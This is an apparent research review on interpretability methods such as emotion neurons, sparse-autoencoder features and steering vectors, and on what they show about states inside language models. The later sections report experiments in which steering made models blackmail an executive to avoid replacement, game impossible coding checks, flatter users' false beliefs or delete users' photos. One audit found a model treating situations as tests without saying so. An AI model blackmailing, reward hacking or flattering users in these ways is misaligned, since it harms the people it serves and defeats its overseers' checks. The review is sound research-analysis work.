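The second ranking was the best at identifying small groups of coordinates from which a probe could read the property. The difference in means was usually worse at this, but the coordinates it selected had the largest effects on the model's output. This is consistent with Haufe and colleagues' warning about probe weights. It also means that the best ranking for reading a property can be poor at identifying the coordinates the model uses.

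Their results also depended heavily on the type of intervention. In layer 2, they could typically set about 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero without changing the error rate. For Spanish gender, setting the top 50 to zero caused errors in 1% of predictions, and none of those errors changed the gender. Shifting the same 50 towards the other gender caused errors in 49%, and in 37% the model predicted the right word with the wrong gender. A test that only removed the coordinates would have missed their influence. But the shifts were large, up to eight times the difference in means, so they show that these coordinates can change the output but don't measure how much the model ordinarily relies on them.

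### Selecting neurons that discriminate between emotions

Studies of "emotion neurons" in current models have had similarly mixed results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, recorded how often each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for six emotions. They converted these rates into shares p that sum to 1, and calculated the entropy:

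H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_6 log p_6)

A neuron's entropy is 0 if it is active for only one emotion and log 6, or 1.79, if it is equally active for all six. Lee and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Setting the disgust neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy at recognising disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. But removing the happiness neurons hardly affected recognition of happiness, and removing the anger neurons slightly improved recognition of anger. The researchers suggest that other neurons compensated. It is also possible that the removed neurons responded to the emotion but had little effect on the answer.

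Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, used the same model and a similar selection method on different dialogues. Setting the selected neurons to zero *raised* accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust. The formula they print may help explain this, because it leaves out the step that makes the shares sum to 1. Without that step, a neuron active on 0.1% of tokens for every emotion would score 0.04, while one active on half of angry tokens and no others would score 0.35. The formula would count the first neuron as more selective, although that neuron doesn't distinguish between emotions at all.

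Zheng and colleagues blame the zeroing method and propose a different one. It selects the 10% of neurons whose average activations differ most and reduces their activations, strengthening the reduction if accuracy on a development set hasn't fallen. Accuracy on the test set then fell by 8 to 14 percentage points. This drop is weak evidence about the selected neurons, because the method strengthens the reduction until accuracy falls. Tuning the reduction the same way for random neurons would be a fairer comparison.

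A neuron can also discriminate between emotions without being unusual. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, scored each neuron in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by how well its highest activation in a text distinguished one emotion from all others. On average, 75% of the neurons in a layer had an AUROC above 0.9. The figure was 98% for sadness and 48% for fear. Reichman and colleagues conclude that emotional information is spread widely and redundantly through the network. That is plausible, but the method can't identify a small group of neurons that produces this information.

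Some of this selectivity may come from the texts. The figure was already 76% in the first layer, before the model could have combined much context. A neuron also has more chances to reach a high activation in a longer text, so if the sad texts were longer, most neurons would appear selective for sadness.

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) has the most informative comparison. It tests four ways of selecting neurons against random selection, in models that process speech. The researchers recorded how often each neuron was active for each emotion, removed 0.5% of the neurons, and measured how accurately the model identified emotions in recordings. The table shows the change in accuracy for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in percentage points, averaged over three datasets.

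| Neurons selected for | Change for the same emotion | Average change for other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Being active often | −7.6 | −7.3 |
| Low entropy across emotions | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Activity far from the neuron's average | −13.1 | +0.2 |
| A large gap between the top two emotions | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Nothing (random) | +0.3 | Not applicable |

Frequently active neurons mattered for every emotion, so removing them caused general damage. Removing the low-entropy neurons had almost no effect, which may explain some of the odd results in text models. The last two criteria found neurons whose removal mainly affected the intended emotion, and the same pattern appeared in two other audio models, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Amplifying these neurons raised accuracy for their emotion by about two to three points. Some effects carried over to other datasets, though unevenly.

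This is stronger evidence that the neurons matter to behaviour than a fall in projection would be, because Zhao and colleagues selected the neurons by their activity and judged them by the model's answers. They also randomised the numbering of the answer options, so the effect could not come from neurons that merely promote one option number. Their random masks matched the chosen masks in total size but not in each layer, although matching each layer made little difference in pilot checks. The main limitation is that the task tests recognition, and a neuron that helps a model recognise anger in a speaker's voice may have no role in making the model's own replies angry.

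## Do sparse autoencoder features isolate a state better?

Single neurons are hard to use for locating a state because many respond to several unrelated things, possibly due to superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of a large set of learned units called features. Researchers hope each feature represents one thing. If so, a feature for desperation would exclude the agitation, bodily detail and bad news that a difference in means can also pick up.

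### How an SAE rewrites an activation

The encoder turns an activation h, with *d* numbers, into a list z of *m* feature activations, where *m* is usually much larger than *d*:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + … + z_m d_m

Each d_j is a column of the decoder matrix W_dec and gives feature j's direction in the residual stream. Training minimises a loss with two parts, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) writes as

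L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β(z_1 + … + z_m)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the biases are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can reconstruct the activation with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third can reconstruct it alone with strength 5, so the penalty is smaller. With β = 1, however, the loss is lowest when the third direction has strength 4.5. This gives (2.7, 3.6), with a squared error of 0.25 and a loss of 4.75, compared with 5 for a perfect reconstruction. The sparsity penalty therefore makes the reconstruction less accurate, and whatever the features leave out could include part of the state.

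Researchers can look for a state's features by searching the labels, by comparing how strongly each feature fires on two sets of texts, or by training chosen features on labelled examples.

A feature's label is only a hypothesis. A language model usually writes it after reading the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and those passages may share a topic or a few words as well as the state. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) takes features chosen by contrast and tests them by inserting tokens into text and by using a language model to look for counterexamples. To test a desperation feature, one could insert "eviction" and "overdraft" into a calm story and see whether the words alone make the feature fire.

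A label that correctly describes when a feature fires may still be a poor guide to the effect of adding that feature to the activations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and recommends steering with the second kind. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also describes a gap between how interpretable features are and how well they steer.

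### Features trained on psychiatric symptoms

Training a feature on labelled examples avoids having to search the dictionary for one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, did this for twelve symptoms, six from depression and six from mania, including guilt, low self-esteem, grandiosity and hostility. They studied twelve open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and mainly report results for Qwen3-32B.

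Their SAE takes the average activation over a sentence's tokens as its input. Twelve of its features are also classifiers, one per symptom, and the loss penalises classification errors. Other language models wrote the training sentences. Some sentences expressed or acknowledged a symptom, while others analysed or denied it and were labelled as negative examples. This is a good control for topic, since a feature that fired at any mention of guilt would misclassify the denials.

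In Qwen3-32B, the features' F1 scores ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 across four layers. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect. These scores come from the training data, so they may overstate performance on new text. In a separate dataset, the features' activations rose with the symptom's intensity, but language models wrote and labelled those sentences too.

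To intervene on a symptom, Lee and colleagues added its decoder direction U_j to the activation of every generated token, at four layers:

h ← h + λ (‖h‖ / ‖U_j‖) U_j

A strength of λ = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation. They tried strengths from 0.08 to 0.64 in the Qwen and Llama models. For the main experiments, they chose the strength that activated each feature most without making the text degenerate.

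They then measured how the symptoms influenced one another. The model answered the same 30 questions, on topics such as mood, guilt and risk, in each of 50 rounds. The prompt for each question included the other 29 questions with the model's answers from the previous round, but not its last answer to that question. In the first 25 rounds, the researchers steered one symptom while the model answered the four questions most relevant to it. They did no steering in the last 25 rounds.

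Steering one depression symptom gradually activated the others, and many stayed active after the steering ended. Mania symptoms behaved similarly, but activation spread much less between the two groups. A causal-discovery algorithm found dense loops of influence within each group, keeping only links that appeared in at least 70% of 1,000 resampled datasets. The method relies on the assumption that no unmeasured variable influenced several symptoms at once, which the researchers acknowledge is strong and often hard to justify.

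They conclude that the model's internals may encode a self-sustaining network of symptoms. But only the text of the answers carries over from one round to the next. If a model reads 29 gloomy answers it has written, its thirtieth will probably be gloomy too. The loops therefore run through the model's own output and don't show that one feature activates another inside the network. The researchers also instructed the model that it was capable of subjective experience and should describe it, which makes such answers more likely.

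Lee and colleagues consider the objection that the model is just staying consistent with the text. They argue that consistency can't explain why telling the model to respond normally had less effect with transcripts containing several active symptoms than with transcripts containing one, even though total activation was similar. They regard the single-symptom transcripts as more coherent. One could equally argue the opposite, because gloomy answers about mood, guilt and risk give the model a precedent for each question, while 30 answers about guilt do not.

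Supervision also creates some of the structure that the experiment finds. The researchers chose the twelve symptoms, and two language models labelled the symptoms in each sentence, which could have several. If these models often labelled guilt and depressed mood together, the two features would tend to activate together on later text, whatever the studied model does internally. Repeating the analysis with features trained only on single-label sentences would show how much of the clustering remains.

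A supervised feature may also be close to a difference in means. Suppose the guilt feature fires at strength 1 on every guilt sentence and at 0 on all others. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the decoder direction with the smallest error is the average of what the other features fail to reconstruct in the guilt sentences. If those features reconstruct little more than an average sentence, this direction is roughly the mean activation for guilt sentences minus the mean for all other sentences. The same confounds can then affect it, although other features can absorb some of them.

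In simulated counselling sessions and a resource game, each with about 300 runs per condition, steering along the "negative bias" direction made helpful choices rarer and aggressive, deceptive and avoidant ones more common. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of this change is specific to the symptom.

### Deception features and claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) chose existing features by their labels instead of training new ones. They first found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models often described having experiences when prompted to keep focusing on their own focus. To find out whether such claims were roleplay, they gave Llama 3.3 70B the same prompt while steering features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty", then asked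 it whether it was subjectively conscious.

They used an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. In each trial, they picked two to four deception and roleplay features at random and set each to a value between −0.6 and −0.4 to suppress it, or between +0.4 and +0.6 to amplify it. With 50 trials per condition, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of suppression trials and 16% of amplification trials. The table includes their other checks.

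| Test | Measure | Suppressed | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-focus prompt | Claims of experience | 96% | 16% |
| Three control prompts | Claims of experience | 0% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA | Answers judged truthful | 44% | 20% |
| Violent content | Severity, 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxic content | Severity, 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Sexual content | Severity, 1 to 5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Political content | Severity, 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
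| Self-harm content | Severity, 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims to have experiences were roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should have made those claims more common. It made them less common, so they suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it *denies* having experiences. To test whether the features affect honesty more generally, they used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Suppressing the features gave more truthful answers than amplifying them in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

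The TruthfulQA result is weaker support than it seems. Repeating a misconception isn't necessarily deception, because the model may have learned it. Both scores also come from steered runs, so amplification could have caused the difference by making answers worse in general. Another language model judged each answer using the question but not the benchmark's reference answers.

"Suppressing" a feature by setting it to −0.6 also does more than switch it off. A ReLU feature can't go below zero, so a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction, even where the feature was inactive. That push may have effects unrelated to the feature's label.

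One rival explanation is that steering changed the model's tendency to agree. Answering "yes" to the question always meant claiming experience, and the sample replies under suppression are mostly short affirmations such as "Yes. I am." Berg and colleagues found no claims after the control prompts, one of which was about Roman history, and conclude that the effect is specific to self-focus. But a general shift towards agreement could produce the same pattern. The claim rates of 16% and 96% correspond to log-odds of −1.7 and +3.2, so suppression and amplification could each shift the log-odds by about 2.4, in opposite directions, from a midpoint of 0.8. If the log-odds of a claim after the history prompt are normally −8, the same shift raises them only to −5.6, or about one claim in 270 trials. With 20 trials per condition, the researchers would probably have seen none. Asking whether the model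 *lacks* experience would be a better test, because "no" would then be the claim.

A direction meant to capture claims of consciousness can also capture other claims. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) steered two small models along a direction that separated affirming consciousness from denying it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tried a similar direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that it wasn't specific to consciousness. Adding it raised the model's credence in claims about unseen natural things by 22 points and in spiritual claims by 38 points. The paper's explanation is that nearly all the contrast pairs concerned mental attributes, so the direction mixed affirming consciousness with affirming any attribute of oneself. These directions are not SAE features, so the result doesn't refute the deception experiment, but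 it shows why questions about non-mental attributes are a necessary control.

Trained denials are another possible explanation. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, attributes models' denials of experience to training. It found that a denial in the first turn was the strongest predictor of a denial in the third. The features Berg and colleagues steered might affect this trained response without tracking honesty. Amplifying them produced replies such as "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", so they may also introduce the topic of illusion and machinery, which would make a denial a natural continuation.

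The tests on violent and other disfavoured content were meant to check whether suppression loosened safety training in general. Scores stayed at or near the minimum, which is some evidence that it didn't. Suppression could still have affected the narrower habit of denying consciousness, and Berg and colleagues accept that partial interference with training remains possible. They also raise the possibility that a model imitates human descriptions of experience without representing this as a performance. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) considers this the correct explanation. On this view, the model isn't pretending, so deception features have little to do with whether its claims are true.

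Berg and colleagues also don't report a basic control, the effect of steering random features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) includes this control, comparing the effect of steering its deception features with the effects of steering random groups of the same size. If few random groups changed claims of experience as much as Berg and colleagues' deception features did, the features labeled as deception would at least be unusual.

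Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the deception-feature experiment by December 2026. The nearest work is on introspection, where researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the concept. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on many models and examined how denials of mental states affect the answers. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Inferring anything about a model's states from a change in its yes-or-no answers is therefore risky, but these results don't explain why the deception features had the effect they did.

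### Looking for a pain feature

The pain study, which Berg also worked on, tested feature labels more directly. Before building the pain direction described earlier, Tagliabue and colleagues searched the labelled features of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B. They ran their 200 sentences in both wordings and both grammatical persons, and read features either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. This made 1,600 runs per model. They then made 15 comparisons, such as physical pain against harmless bodily sensations, and took the 50 features with the largest differences in each. For the next stage, they kept the features that were in the top 50 in at least three comparisons.

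None of the 110 remaining features reliably tracked pain. One of the most frequent, which appeared in 12 of the 15 comparisons, had a label about the user expressing a subjective emotional experience. Others tracked negative feeling in general, or scenes of escape, injury and recovery. Only one of the seven features with "pain" in the label fired, and only in one or two comparisons. None of the seven fired when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" before the pain sentences.

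The models did have the relevant information, since all three completed the pain sentences with words of distress and all 20 sentences about physical pain with "Pain". Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that pain may be spread over features with other labels, that it may lie along a direction the SAE doesn't separate cleanly, or that the models may have no distinct representation of pain and combine other representations when they write about it. The pain direction they found afterwards makes the last explanation less likely, though how much of that direction remains depends on the controls.

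The search was preliminary, and its selection rule could have missed a good feature. Ranking by the size of the difference favours features that fire strongly, so a weak feature that fired only for pain might never reach the top 50. A feature specific to grief might not appear in enough comparisons to be selected. The result therefore gives researchers more reason to distrust a "pain" label than to conclude that no combination of features represents pain.

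### Features against a difference in means

The earlier breakdown of a difference in means into properties also works with SAE features, plus a term for the error e that the SAE leaves in each activation. For the pain sentences P and the controls C,

μ_P − μ_C = Σ_j (z̄_j,P − z̄_j,C) d_j + (ē_P − ē_C)

where a bar means an average, so each feature's weight is the difference in its average activation.

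Suppose the dictionary has no feature for pain in general but has five perpendicular features for different kinds of pain. Each fires at strength 1 on a different fifth of the pain sentences and never on the controls. A single feature fires on one pain sentence in five and ties with the controls on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The difference in means gives each of the five features a weight of 0.2. All pain sentences then project equally far along that direction, and farther than any control, so its AUROC is 1. A researcher looking at features one at a time could easily conclude that pain was missing from the dictionary.

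A single feature can be more specific, because it can exclude a confound such as hospitals if the SAE has learned the state and the confound separately. Some evidence suggests that steering with features can be selective. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered features for the "dark triad" of antisocial traits, and the score for claiming credit for a team's work rose from 2 to 4. Scores for letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect stayed at 1.

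A difference in means uses the whole activation, while SAE features cover only the part the SAE reconstructs and leave out the error term. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* notes that changing the sparsity can trade accuracy for finer features. Finer features make it more likely that a concept is split among several of them. Finding no desperation feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would lack one.

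In recent comparisons, single sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had no clear advantage for detecting a known distinction. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested whether activations in Qwen3.6-27B distinguished entities the model knew from those it didn't. The best SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.859 for the difference in means and 0.887 for a trained probe. These differences were within the statistical uncertainty, but steering with the single best feature had no detectable effect. Earlier benchmark results cited in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) showed that better detection doesn't necessarily mean better steering. These results don't directly concern emotion. But because researchers can write both calm and desperate text, a difference in means is the more reliable starting point for that distinction,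 and the features that make it up can help reveal its confounds.

SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know in advance which state to look for, but newer methods compete for that role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so a description that mentions desperation is also a hypothesis. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, including changing the prompts.

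## What does adding the direction to the activations show?

Labels and projections leave open whether a model uses a direction. Steering, which tests this, usually replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where v is the direction, with length 1, and α is the dose, expressed as a fraction of the activation's length. Suppose h is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and v is (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to it. A dose of 0.05 adds a vector of length 0.25, which gives (2.8, 4.15) and turns the activation by about 3 degrees. A dose of 0.6 gives (0.6, 5.8) and turns it by 31 degrees.

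Papers report doses in different units. Sofroniew and colleagues use the average length of activations at the layer instead of ‖h‖, which makes little difference. Tagliabue and colleagues multiply an unnormalised pain vector by a coefficient, so the same coefficient can give different doses in different models. Ferrara converted their coefficient of 1 for Qwen2.5-32B into a dose of about 0.74.

The choice of layers also affects the strength of the intervention. Additions at successive layers accumulate, so a dose of 0.05 at each of ten layers can add up to about half the activation's length. Steering can also be too weak if it is applied at a late layer. Tagliabue and colleagues found the pain direction at a layer where their vector was only a tenth as long as the activation. They judged that adding it there would have no effect, so they moved to an earlier layer, where the ratio was about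 0.6.

Researchers can also steer all the tokens in the conversation, only those in the reply, or only those that describe one option. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ferrara found that steering only the tokens of a task left 59% of the answers unchanged. Steering the answer tokens as well cut this to 17%.

If adding the vector changes the model's behaviour, the vector can produce that change at the strength used. This doesn't show that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way. Without the intervention, its activations may never go that far along the direction, and adding a large enough vector may disturb computations that normally respond to something else.

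### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

The emotion vectors came from stories, so steering with them might just make Claude continue a story. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the steered model "What just happened?" It still replied that the conversation had only just begun, and didn't invent events like those in the stories. With the prompt "He feels", each vector raised the probability of the word for its emotion.

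Their preference test used 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model chose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Before steering, an activity's score correlated at 0.71 with its projection on the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with its projection on the "hostile" vector.

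They then split the activities in half and steered only the tokens describing activities in one half, at a strength of 0.5 across the middle layers. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of winning a match would have a 77% chance after the "blissful" shift and a 15% chance after the "hostile" one.

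They repeated this with 35 vectors. A vector's correlation with preference in the unsteered test predicted the size of its effect when added well (the two correlated at 0.85). But an emotion's correlation with preference was also closely related to how pleasant the emotion is (0.76), so one pleasant-to-unpleasant axis could explain much of the pattern, which means the 35 vectors are not 35 independent confirmations.

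The test also shows why a correlation can't replace an intervention. Projections onto the "blissful" and "hostile" directions correlated with preference about equally well at every layer, but steering with these directions had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

### Did the preference change, or the reading of the option?

A model could choose a steered activity because it finds the activity more attractive or because it no longer recognises it. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model still recognised activities by asking for descriptions of them while steering the same kind of tokens at several strengths.

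At a steering strength of 0.1, the model still refused to help defraud elderly people, whichever vector was added. With the "blissful" vector at 0.3, it still discussed the fraud but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the same vector made it write about brightening someone's day, with no mention of fraud. The "hostile" vector at 0.5 produced a stream of insults in response to both the fraud request and a request to explain science.

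The researchers conclude that the model still understood the activities at intermediate strengths, and that strong steering may confuse it. But the main preference test used a strength of 0.5, at which these descriptions no longer matched the activity. Part of the changes of 212 and −303 points may therefore come from the model misreading the options. The results at 0.3 are better evidence of a change in preference.

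The steering strength of 0.5 was probably also far outside the ordinary range. The activities' projections on the "blissful" vector ran from −0.019 to 0.038. If these figures are fractions of the activation's length, as steering strengths are, 0.5 is about nine times the width of that range.

### Blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy

The behavioural tests used much smaller doses, from −0.1 to +0.1. In one version of the blackmail scenario, a new system is about to replace the AI assistant. To test reward hacking (passing a task's checks without doing what the task intends), Sofroniew and colleagues used seven programming tasks whose checks no legitimate solution could pass. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers unrealistically fast.

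| Steering | Blackmail in this scenario | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Over all seven programming tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% to 70% as the dose of "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1, and fell from about 65% to 10% as the dose of "calm" increased over the same range. The pattern was fairly consistent across tasks.

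Subtracting the direction instead of adding it reverses the effect, which is good evidence that the direction matters. If steering merely disrupted the model, we would expect adding and subtracting the same amount to have similar effects.

Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect of desperation isn't just an effect of unpleasantness. But a reduction alone is weak evidence about an emotion, because blackmail takes planning, which steering can disrupt. The blackmail rate can also fall while behaviour gets worse. It peaked at a dose of about 0.025 of "angry" and then declined. At 0.1, the assistant told the whole company about the executive's affair, which gave away its leverage and didn't count as blackmail. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

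Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the assistant showed fewer moral reservations. Apparently, some unpleasant emotions help restrain the model.

In the sycophancy test, users told the model implausible beliefs, such as that their paintings predicted the future. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more inclined to agree, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. With the "loving" vector at 0.1, the model encouraged the painter's belief and called it a gift. With "calm" at −0.1, it swore and told the painter to see a psychiatrist immediately. The "calm" vector reduces blackmail and reward hacking but increases sycophancy, so it is not simply a direction for good behaviour.

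### The pain buttons

Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations of all 25 of their models while giving them neutral prompts, such as one about putting an object in a drawer. As they increased the strength, the models wrote about vague discomfort, then about worthlessness and failure, but rarely about the body. Eventually the models produced repetition or nonsense.

To test how adding the direction affects choices, the researchers used the 7B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, fine-tuned to stop replying that an AI feels no pain. They placed each model in one of 101 short conversations, told it what two buttons did, and asked it to name one. They added the direction at a single layer on every new token.

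Without steering, the 32B and 72B models chose harmful deletions in 0 to 5% of trials. With the pain direction added, they chose them in 51 to 94%, even though pressing the button gave them nothing in return. The table gives results for the 32B model.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, not press an inert switch | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
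| Delete its own weights, not press an inert switch | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, not turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, not turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, not their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Agree with a false claim, not correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

Both buttons in the spam comparison delete something, so a general preference for deletion or for eventful options can't explain the choice. The steering also didn't simply break the model. Under pain steering, it answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering, and it almost never chose to send the user a false answer.

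The effect requires a fairly precise coefficient. At half that coefficient, most choices stayed close to unsteered ones. At one and a half times the coefficient, they depended on which button the prompt described first.

Ferrara found that button order could matter a great deal even at the original coefficient. In a rerun with the released Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt said that one button would relieve the model's pain but delete the user's photos, and that the other would do nothing. Under pain steering, the model deleted the photos in 92% of trials when the prompt described that button first, and in 16% when it came second. The average of 54% mostly reflects a preference for the first option.

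Order can't explain the highest rates in the table. Each figure averages equal numbers of trials in each order, so an average of 83% against the lamp means the rate was at least 66% in the less favourable order, and an average of 94% against spam means it was at least 88%. With an average of 75%, the rate in the less favourable order could be as low as 50%.

### Disrupted harm avoidance, or escape from pain?

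The experiment began as a test of whether a model would accept a bad consequence in order to end a pain-like state. Tagliabue and colleagues now conclude that steering disrupts the model's avoidance of harm, and that the model isn't trying to escape the state.

If the model were seeking relief, it should have chosen the harmful button more often when that button also offered relief. Instead, the 32B model chose to delete the photos in 55% of trials when doing so was also supposed to relieve its pain, and in 75% when no relief was offered. When the relief button had no drawback and the other button did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model.

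Models were less likely to press the same button again if the first press had really switched the steering off. This had looked more like relief-seeking, but pressing again depended on whether any steering was still active, whatever its direction. In the 32B model, the gap in repeat presses between a fake and a working button was 58 percentage points with the pain vector and 52 with random vectors.

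The choices don't show that the steered model prefers harm either. For four pairs of buttons, the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse. The unsteered model always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. The steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, but it never named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse.

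"Disrupted harm avoidance" describes these choices well but doesn't explain them. The pain direction might make the model more likely to name whichever option has the more distressing description. This would fit the answers about better and worse, and the finding that steering made the model less likely to choose to send a sincere compliment. One could test this explanation with a harmless button that has a sad description, such as one that displays a poem about a lost child.

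Tagliabue and colleagues also suggest a kind of passive coping, as when animals stop trying to avoid pain they have learned they can't escape. This would explain why the model doesn't seek relief, but so would a direction that has nothing to do with pain and only interferes with choices. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a prediction on which they differ.

There is also no evidence that the pain direction causes such choices in ordinary use. The researchers tested the model, without adding a vector, on 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslighted it. These conversations raise the projection on the pain direction, but the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 first choices. A milder harmful option might have produced a different result.

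### Which control directions should researchers use?

The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length as the target vector, to test whether any change of that size would have the same effect. An average over only a few random vectors can hide large differences among them, so the number used matters.

Tagliabue and colleagues later tested 100 random directions on the 32B model. For four choices in which the harmful button offered no relief, the typical random direction led to harm in 5 to 21% of trials, compared with 76 to 94% for the pain direction. At most five of the 100 matched the pain direction on any one of these choices. For buttons that promised relief, the pain direction exceeded only 78 of the 100, and it was close to the median on the button that made the model's next answer worse.

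A few random directions can thus be as disruptive as the pain direction. With 5,120 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 with the pain direction, so overlap between them is unlikely to explain the disruption. The model can evidently stop avoiding harm for reasons unrelated to pain.

Vectors of equal length can also disturb the output by different amounts, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. Ferrara corrected for this by matching random directions on their impact. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, P, and with it, Q:

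JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over all possible next tokens, and the divergence is 0 when steering doesn't change the probabilities. Ferrara calculated the average divergence over the model's own unsteered answers to 16 tasks, so that the steered and unsteered probabilities followed the same text. Ferrara then rescaled each random vector until its average divergence was within about 3% of the pain vector's.

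In the 7B and 8B models, the rescaled random vectors were 0.94 to 1.31 times as long as the pain vector, so matching on length had been roughly adequate but sometimes made the random vectors too weak. Ferrara used the impact-matched vectors to study whether models report injected pain. Both versions of the button task matched random vectors only on length. Because the choices are sensitive to dose, a random vector 31% longer might have produced noticeably more harm.

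Even an impact-matched random direction can't show that an effect is specific to pain, because it has no emotional content. Testing that requires comparing pain with a neighbouring state such as sadness, and the result can depend on the alternative the model is offered. In Ferrara's rerun, the fine-tuned 32B model deleted the photos 62% of the time under sadness and 73% under pain when the alternative was an inert switch. When the alternative was the lamp, the rates were 16% under sadness and 83% under pain.

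A random direction can, however, be a harder comparison than a neighbouring state. In the released 7B model, the rates against the lamp were 44% for pain, 28% for a random direction and 20% for sadness. Comparing pain only with sadness would have made the effect look more specific than it was.

### Fear without another negative emotion to compare

Sometimes researchers have no usable neighbouring state. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, while it judged whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. Zhou derived the fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes, after filtering out images of damaged buildings. Without steering, the model identified 27.0% of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test set. Adding the fear direction raised this to 75.7%, and subtracting it stopped the model from calling any building unsafe.

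Signal detection theory can separate better judgement from greater readiness to raise an alarm. If H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model calls unsafe, F is the share of other buildings that it calls unsafe, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means that it needs less evidence to call a building unsafe. Fear steering lowered c by 1.515, from 1.354 to −0.161, while d′ fell by 0.493. The model therefore called buildings unsafe on less evidence, without getting better at identifying the unsafe ones. The c and d′ values imply that false alarms rose from none to about 10 of the 28 buildings that were not unsafe.

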